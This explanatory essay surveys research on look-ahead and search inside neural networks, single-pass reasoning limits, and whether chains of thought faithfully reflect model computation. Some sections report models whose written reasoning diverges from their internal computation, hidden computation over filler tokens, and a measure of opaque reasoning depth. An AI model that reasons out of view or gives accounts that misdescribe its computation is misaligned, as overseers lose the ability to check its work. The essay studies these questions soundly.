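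A network that chooses well in one pass might have learned only what good moves look like, or it might work out some of their consequences within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of working out consequences in Leela's 15-layer network, with the outside search switched off. The network keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for where it stores information about a particular move. The team used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

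The first experiment used activation patching. The researchers changed one detail of a position to greatly alter the network's choice. They then copied the network's activations for one square, at one layer, from the changed position into a run on the original. If this changes the output, that square held information the network was using. In the middle layers, patching the square where the player would move a piece two turns ahead, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

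Jenner and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that passes information between squares. They deleted one link out of about 1.5 million, the one carrying information from that future move's landing square back to the immediate move's landing square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a small program for reading a given fact from a network's activations. It identified the future move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

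The probe shows that the network contains information about the future move, and the other two experiments show that it uses that information. Together they are good evidence of look-ahead on hard tactical puzzles, which the researchers chose because they were likely to need it. Search also requires comparing alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so their results aren't yet evidence of search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it were considering both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but they were faint, and the results varied a lot with the type of position.

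In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed how a newer Leela network computed different candidate moves and found that these computations ran largely in parallel. In one position White had an immediate checkmate, which a program with no judgement could find by trying every legal move, but the network gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this preference to the network putting too much weight on defensive considerations around another pawn.

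The network may make mistakes like this one even after finding the answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not, usually because the last layers favoured safer play. Jenner's experiments showed look-ahead operating in these puzzles much as it did in the ones the network solved. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The full program also recovered them with enough outside search. So the network contains both something like calculation and a set of habits that sometimes override it. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence that a system can't reason, but finding an algorithm inside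 a network doesn't guarantee that the algorithm decides the output.

Researchers have found clearer signs of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these experiments is recurrent (it runs the same layers repeatedly), and its designers gave it no separate planning program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read the network's plan for each square of the board, and found evidence suggesting that it searches internally, sometimes considering variations on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reconstructed much of how the network represents and builds a plan. Showing the network the opening position ten times before its first move, to give it extra time to compute, raised its solve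 rate by 4.7%. These results make it plausible that language models could also plan internally, but don't show that they do.

### What games supply that other problems lack

AlphaZero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules. It uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise when a game has ended and score the result. It can therefore try out millions of moves using only computing time, and the final score is always correct. A company choosing a strategy or a doctor choosing a treatment has no such simulator and may wait years for a result that is hard to interpret.

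Formal mathematics comes closer to chess and Go because Lean can verify proofs, but the options are much less restricted. AlphaZero's chess network chooses from a fixed list of 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate claim. Chess and Go also allow self-play, which provides an opponent of equal strength at every stage. Every game produces a result to learn from, even when both sides play at random. In mathematics, if every attempt to prove a theorem fails, a checker that only marks attempts right or wrong leaves no successful attempts to reinforce in training.

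Games also make it easier to learn which positions are promising. In the 30-step example, knowing after each move whether the solver was still on the right path made nearly all of the search unnecessary. AlphaZero's value estimate, learned from millions of finished games, is an imperfect version of that knowledge. Training a similar estimate for mathematics would require many problems that the system can already solve, including some nearly as hard as those it can't.

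Sandmann and colleagues compare AlphaZero's loop to the training of reasoning models, in which the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought. The comparison is fair, but AlphaZero's search gives graded feedback on the alternatives at every move, whereas the simplest training for reasoning models gives one score for a whole chain. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. Jones's exchange rate between training and search comes from positions in a single game, all under the same rules. Mathematical problems vary much more, so extra training on some of them may save much less search on the rest.

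## What can a model work out before it writes anything down?

Leela's chess network computes some of the consequences of its moves in a single forward pass, and a language model might do something similar before it produces a token. If learned inference ever happens without trial and error, it should happen in a single pass, because the model can't write out an attempt, notice a mistake and start again. None of this computation appears in the text, so researchers have to prove theorems about it, look inside the model, or test what the model can answer without writing out any steps.

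### The limit set by the number of layers

Each layer of a transformer works on every token of the text at once, but it can only use results from earlier layers. A model with 100 layers can therefore do many steps in parallel but only about 100 in sequence. Theorists describe this limit with TC0, the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with its length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. TC0 includes multiplying two long numbers, but most computer scientists think it excludes following an arbitrarily long series of instructions in which each depends on the previous result.

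A chain of thought lifts the limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it may write. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, a polynomial number of steps lets transformers solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program. Such proofs typically have the model write down the simulated machine's state after each step, so that no single pass has to carry out more than one. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform about 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

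These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights. They don't show whether training finds those weights, or how hard a problem a particular model can solve in one pass.

### How researchers trace a computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore used a replacement model, described in their companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, which approximates the work of the neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to output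 the name of a capital city.

For a given prompt, the team calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They remove the weak links, group features with similar meanings, and get a diagram of the steps that seem to have led to the answer. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, they suppress one group of features in the original model, or add another, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. They choose the labels and groups before these tests, so they can't adjust them to fit the results.

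### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or simply learned from its training text that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" go together. Lindsey and colleagues found both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct association between Dallas and Austin operated at the same time.

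The interventions showed that the model's answer depended on the two-step route. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

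One example doesn't show how general the ability is. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested it on newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a different tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

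The pattern for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

Shortcuts are harder to rule out by looking only at the answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. So a model can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them in its layers.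 Whatever it has learned about combining facts is less general than a rule of logic, which would work equally well on any pair.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, but it can work out possible rhymes for a line of verse before writing any of it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then look for a word that fit. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

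The model therefore chose the ending early and wrote towards it. The July 2026 experiments showed the same thing in a newer model, where changing the planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning". Models may not always plan this way, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

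The model has both "rabbit" and "habit" active and keeps one, which could be called a very small search. But nobody has shown that it works out a line for each word and compares the lines. It may just associate both words with "grab it", one more strongly than the other.

### Addition without carrying

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the last digits, carrying the one and adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel routes instead. One estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one.

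*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules in separate neurons, each of which recognises a numerical pattern and makes certain answers more likely. For instance, the researchers matched one neuron to results between 4 and 6. It boosts the answer 5, but also 948 and 891, so it would be unreliable on its own. The model gets the right answer when enough neurons boost it.

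The two accounts describe similar machinery, and I think the difference between a heuristic and an algorithm is smaller here than the names suggest.

If the estimate is off by no more than four, only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the two routes together always give the right sum. A few rough rules can together give exact answers for the numbers they cover, but they may not work for longer ones. Neither account involves brute force, because the model doesn't try possible sums and check them.

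The rules also apply to a wider range of problems than "bag of heuristics" might imply. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements. It was also active in academic citations, where the year of publication is the journal's volume number plus the year before its founding. Replacing the feature changed the predicted year as expected.

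Models can also do several steps of arithmetic in order within one pass. When the July 2026 team gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21 becoming the strongest pattern first, then 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. Further interventions confirmed that the model used these values at those depths. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that when researchers removed the strongest word patterns throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Multi-step problems thus depend on intermediate results of this kind, though much of what a model does seems not to need them.

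### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist, but not how often a model uses them. The features also reproduce the original neurons imperfectly, so the team fills the gaps with "error nodes", which correct the totals but can't be interpreted.

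A more serious gap is that the method takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why information passes between particular tokens. The diagram for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small" left out an important step that worked by redirecting attention. A model might compare candidates in this way, so a diagram with a single route to the answer is weak evidence that the model compared no others.

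The Jacobian lens has different limitations. It mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are too noisy to interpret. Swaps of number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong patterns for them.

### Searching a graph in one pass

Suppose we know that Alice is a mammal, that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that animals with fur shed, and that warm-blooded animals can shiver. The right first step in proving that Alice can shiver is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" is also true but doesn't help with the proof, and a solver can only know this by looking ahead. We can draw a problem like this as a graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each rule. The task is then to find the next point on a path to the goal.

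Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on hundreds of millions of these problems. Training on ordinary random graphs worked badly, because few of them required looking more than a step or two ahead. A six-layer model became almost perfect when trained on graphs that required varying amounts of look-ahead and offered no easy shortcuts. A model trained on problems up to 12 steps deep could also solve problems 13 and 14 steps deep, but no deeper.

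The researchers then found that the trained models store, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. If one layer has stored that A leads to B and that B leads to C, the next can add that A leads to C. Merging paths this way can double their length at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps and ten layers 1,024.

This is search, and it is indiscriminate in one respect, because the model works out what is reachable from every point, including points irrelevant to the question. But it needs only a record for each pair of points and never lists the possible paths, whose number can grow exponentially. The method works only if the whole graph is in the prompt. Nobody can write out every statement that might occur in the proof of a hard theorem, so a solver must decide which ones to consider.

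As the graphs grew, the chance that an eight-layer model would learn the task with a fixed amount of training fell almost to zero. Neither making the models bigger nor letting them write out intermediate steps helped, although writing out the steps reduced the number of layers they needed. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve the problem with standard training, but allowed that much larger models or a different training schedule might.

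Later work attributes more of the failure to the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points in a graph are connected if every connected pair is joined by a route of at most 3^L steps. If most training graphs are within this limit, the model learns an exact method. If most are beyond it, the model learns a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. Removing the graphs beyond the limit from the training data led ordinary transformers to learn the exact method too. Such graphs can't fully explain the earlier failures, since Saparov's six-layer model already had more layers than its graphs required. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that the kind of graph also matters, and *Transformers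 Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) offers a proof that training can produce graph search.

These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so their failures are weak evidence of how large a graph Claude or GPT can handle. But they show that a transformer can have enough layers to carry out a method and still not learn it.

### How hard a problem can current models solve at once?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested how well commercial models do when they must answer immediately. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt found that GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of such two-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and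 Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-step questions no model did much better than chance. Greenblatt gave the two newer models filler tokens, meaningless text before the answer that gives a model more parallel computation. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so he counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

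The failures at four steps seem to come more from the difficulty of recalling each fact from the weights in time for later layers to use it than from a shortage of layers. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones.

Models also do better when they can recall facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the atomic number of an element, 85.7% of the time. When it had to use such a sum to name an element, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that can do far more in parallel than in sequence.

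Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how long people need for math problems that a model solves half the time without writing anything first. For Opus 4.5 the estimate was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months. The problems came from relatively easy competition math, of which Opus 4.5 solved 45% in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a typical entrant in a selective American school competition would need for each problem, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact number of minutes. If the trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 should solve about half of the problems that take people nine minutes.

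A research problem is much harder than nine minutes of school competition mathematics, so a model that solves one must do most of the work over many passes. In today's standard design, the results of one pass can return to the first layer only as written tokens. Other designs could feed activations back without turning them into text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking this by measuring the longest sequence of computations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read.

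## Is the written chain of thought a derivation, a search or neither?

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers a hard question, and people interpret this text in three ways. Some see a derivation, in which each step follows from earlier ones and leads to the answer. Others see a search, in which the model tries approaches and drops those that fail. Sceptics think it may be neither, because the words could help a model reach an answer without describing how it does so.

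Whether the text accurately describes the computation and whether writing it helps the computation are separate questions. Some models do better if they can write a row of dots before answering, even though the dots don't describe the computation. Someone who sees an answer at once and then explains it to a colleague, on the other hand, may give an accurate account that played no part in finding it. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes "reasoning text", the words as a reader understands them, from "reasoning tokens", the same words as they carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next.

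When a problem needs more sequential steps than a transformer has layers, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it writes. The theory does not require those tokens to be in a form that people would interpret correctly.

### Models that write out a search

Language models learn mostly from finished work, which rarely shows the failed attempts behind it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested what happens when a model also learns from the failures. They used the game Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A written record of the search for a solution is much longer. In one of the team's examples, the solver tries five opening moves and five continuations of each before it finds 74 − 44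 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

"Stream of Search" used 12 simple search programs to attempt 500,000 arithmetic problems and recorded the attempts as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only 57% of these records ended in a solution. A transformer with 250 million weights was trained on the records, and an identical one was trained on a correct solution to every problem, with the searching left out. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems and the other solved 25.73%. The search-trained model did the arithmetic and kept track of its position without outside software, making about two arithmetic mistakes per attempt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from backtracking, because a model that writes out a search also writes far more text and so uses more computation.

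The team then trained the model further by rewarding correct answers. The improved versions solved about 36% of a sample of problems that the search programs had failed to solve when producing the records, and about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 programs could solve. They also examined fewer positions per solution, so the training had amortised part of the search.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen searching that a model has picked up from ordinary text. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion weights the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. The team looked for four habits in the models' output: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen had shown all four more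 often before training, and its improvement came with more checking and backtracking.

To find out whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on examples that displayed them. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well, while placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. So on this task Llama needed to learn how to search, and extra tokens alone were not enough.

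Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as that a product was too high, and just listed one attempt after another until it reached the target. The model was presumably still judging its attempts within its layers, but its text now recorded less of the computation, so a reader would take the process for brute force.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) found that leading reasoning models of the time searched badly. The models explored the same ground repeatedly, took invalid steps and drew conclusions that did not follow, and their performance fell sharply as problems became more complex. These results support the view that the models do search, even if they do it poorly. Even a disorderly search within one chain has an advantage over separate attempts, because the model can use what it learned from a failed approach.

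### Records of the wrong maze

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". On this account, a model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing patterns from its training, rather than looking up stored text. His group had found that GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, where the task is to plan how to restack blocks. When they renamed the objects and actions, its accuracy collapsed, though ordinary planning programs could still solve the problems. However, GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so this is weak evidence about models that write long chains of thought.

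Kambhampati has since extended the account to reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine, he compared a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words matter little as long as they bring up something useful. He also thinks describing its own steps would be harder for a model than guessing the solution.

His laboratory tested whether the words in a chain of thought need to make sense. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used logs of A* as the chains of thought. A* is a standard search program that always continues from the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Its rules are exact, so software can check whether a log that a model writes is valid.

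Researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their logs and solutions. They trained a second on the same mazes and solutions but swapped the logs, so that each log described a search through a different maze. A third trained on the mazes and solutions without logs. The table shows how many test mazes each model solved. None of the models had trained on cave-like mazes.

| Training text | Familiar kind of maze | Cave-like mazes | Familiar kind, after reinforcement learning |
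|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | not reported |
| Correct logs and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| Swapped logs and correct solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% | 99.5% |

A log of the wrong maze therefore helped at least as much as a log of the right one, and far more than no log. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share they swapped neared 100%. They concluded that the text has to follow a consistent pattern but doesn't have to be correct.

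The model trained on correct logs wrote valid ones for 97.7% of the familiar mazes it solved. But in a model trained on another kind of maze, reinforcement learning raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1% and lowered the share of those solutions with a valid log from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the solution, so training did not penalize invalid logs. Commercial reasoning models may have the same problem. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

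The swapped logs show that a model can learn to solve mazes without a meaningful chain of thought, but a model trained on correct logs may still use their content. Mazes may also require meaningful text less than most problems do. The model sees every possible step at once, as with Saparov's graphs but unlike in a research problem, so it could do much of the path-finding in parallel and use the log mainly for extra computation. But Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, a general language model, on the same material, so the effect isn't limited to models trained only on mazes.

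They also compared the length of the models' logs with that of A*'s own logs. For the model trained on correct logs, the linear correlation across all the kinds of maze was 0.008, although the rank correlation was 0.41. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes giving such a model a grid with no walls, where A* needs hardly any search. The model often wrote extremely long logs, and often reached its length limit. The length of a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of how much search a problem needed.

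### What dots can and cannot replace

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with a row of meaningless dots. The task was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short string of digits, added column by column, with only the last digit of each column's sum counted. With the dots, a transformer with four layers and 34 million weights got every answer right on lists of 12 items. Models that had to answer immediately got 66%, which is close to guessing.

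The model learned to use the dots only with a particular kind of training data. Half of its training examples had sums of pairs of items in place of the dots, and the model could calculate each sum independently of the others. When the researchers trained models on dots alone, or on worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the dots brought almost no benefit. This matches the theory that dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel but no more in sequence. They can't replace a chain of thought on a problem that needs many dependent steps.

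Earlier large models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler dots, but some newer models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, on small systems of equations. Filler text raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, though it had no special training in using filler. On adding two recalled facts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Across four kinds of task, the researchers used another language model to interpret the activations over the filler and recovered intermediate values with 82–94% accuracy, which shows that the hidden computation went through recognisable steps that were absent from the visible text.

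Brauer and colleagues also examined DeepSeek V3 while it wrote out its working for the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, much as they do when the model answers at once, but spread over the dots. With written working, each value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it. We would expect this if the model were deriving the answer in the order it describes, so it is fairly direct evidence that a chain of thought can be an accurate record. However, the prompts contained worked examples in a fixed format, and a long chain that a model writes in its own way may not match its computation as closely.

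### Steps that change the answer

If a chain of thought is a derivation, changing a step should often change the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* on eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step that repeats earlier work may be unnecessary when that work is intact but still able to produce the answer when it isn't. The step's score is the average size of the two changes. If altering the step lowers the probability from 90% to 60% with the earlier steps intact and from 40% to 30% with them altered, the score is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

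Zhao and colleagues called steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of a 120-billion-weight model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly ruined it. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, after the researchers altered earlier numbers, the chain still contained a correct check, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

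These results are evidence against reading the whole text as a derivation, but a search would produce many such steps too, because an abandoned approach usually leaves no trace in the final answer, even if it was sensible to try. Chains of thought are also repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing any single step rarely made a meaningful difference, because models could recover the answer from the other steps.

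In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's provisional answer typically keeps changing until the model commits to one, often in a single step and well before the chain ends. The remaining steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping the models once they had committed shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The changing guesses before commitment look like search, while much of the text afterward seems to contribute nothing, at least on the problems they tested.

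Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a simpler test on 16 models. They asked each model to reason step by step, deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the final answer changed. On school mathematics problems, it changed in 87.5% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and in over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models depend on their steps.

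That conclusion seems too strong. The questions were easy, so the stronger models could probably have answered many of them without any steps. Basu and Chakraborty also classified xAI's Grok-4 as lacking this training because of how it behaved in the test, so that part of their argument is circular. And o4-mini changed its answer 88% of the time even when judging whether a review was positive or negative. Losing one sentence of explanation shouldn't usually change a careful reader's judgment of a review, so a high score may partly measure how easily an edited text confuses a model.

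Basu and Chakraborty's results for Kimi-K2.5 show that a chain can help even if no single step is necessary. The model solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The 2% is doubtful, because without steps the model also got only 3% of the reviews right, where guessing would get about half. Basu and Chakraborty got similar results with other answer formats, but a score that far below chance suggests that something else was going wrong.

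*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes tests on two models, with 14 and 8 billion weights. Researchers had each model rewrite its chain of thought from a given sentence onwards and measured how much the final answers changed. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. The text therefore seems to help determine which approach these models pursue, as we would expect in a guided search.

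A model that depends on its stated steps is not necessarily more accurate. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the earlier text that influences each step with the earlier steps that logically support it. When text outside the logical support influenced the final answer more strongly, models tended to be less certain of that answer but weren't consistently more likely to be wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the chain of thought before it is faithful.

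### What the companies publish

When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck about the unit distance proof, he replied that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought and that anyone could read it. OpenAI calls the released text an "abridged version". According to Quanta Magazine, two human experts rewrote it with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The magazine also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private. An abridged chain is poor evidence about whether the model searched, because people who make a long chain readable tend to cut the dead ends and repeated attempts.

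Bubeck dismissed the sceptical papers of summer 2025, and said that Apple's results in "The Illusion of Thinking" came from a training quirk absent from models since GPT-5.5. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest products. This is a fair objection to relying on the experiments of Pfau and colleagues or on the main maze experiments, which used models with fewer than half a billion weights. It is less convincing against Zhao and colleagues, who found decorative steps in much larger models, though those were also open.

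The experiments fit better with Mitchell's view that chains of thought help but may not reflect what happens inside the model. She adds that a lot of the text can be removed. Kambhampati and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They agree that the tokens help and that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but they think this readability may be accidental and shouldn't lead users to trust an answer. In one of their studies, people who saw the chain of thought or a summary of it became more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

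Making a chain of thought more readable may make it less useful. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that its accuracy fell when the company retrained it on carefully selected English text. They suggest viewing a chain of thought as text that a model has learned to add to its prompt because it raises the probability of a correct answer. But a correct lemma also raises the probability of a correct proof, so this description fits a derivation as well as it fits text that isn't reasoning.

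Bubeck's comparison with human reasoning is compatible with search, and the experiments suggest that reasoning models' chains probably contain real search, some real derivation and a lot of text that doesn't affect the answer. To find out how much of each went into the unit distance proof, researchers could change steps in the raw chain, let the model continue and see whether it still found the proof, though only OpenAI could do this for now.

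## How much do repeated attempts add, and does training do more than save attempts?

Repeated attempts are easier to study than chains of thought, because researchers can count successes without having to interpret any text. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

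pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 67%, but estimates made this way are too low on average. A better method takes all n attempts, of which c are correct, and works out what share of the possible groups of k contain at least one correct attempt:

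pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value. The score for a whole test, often called coverage, is the average over its problems.

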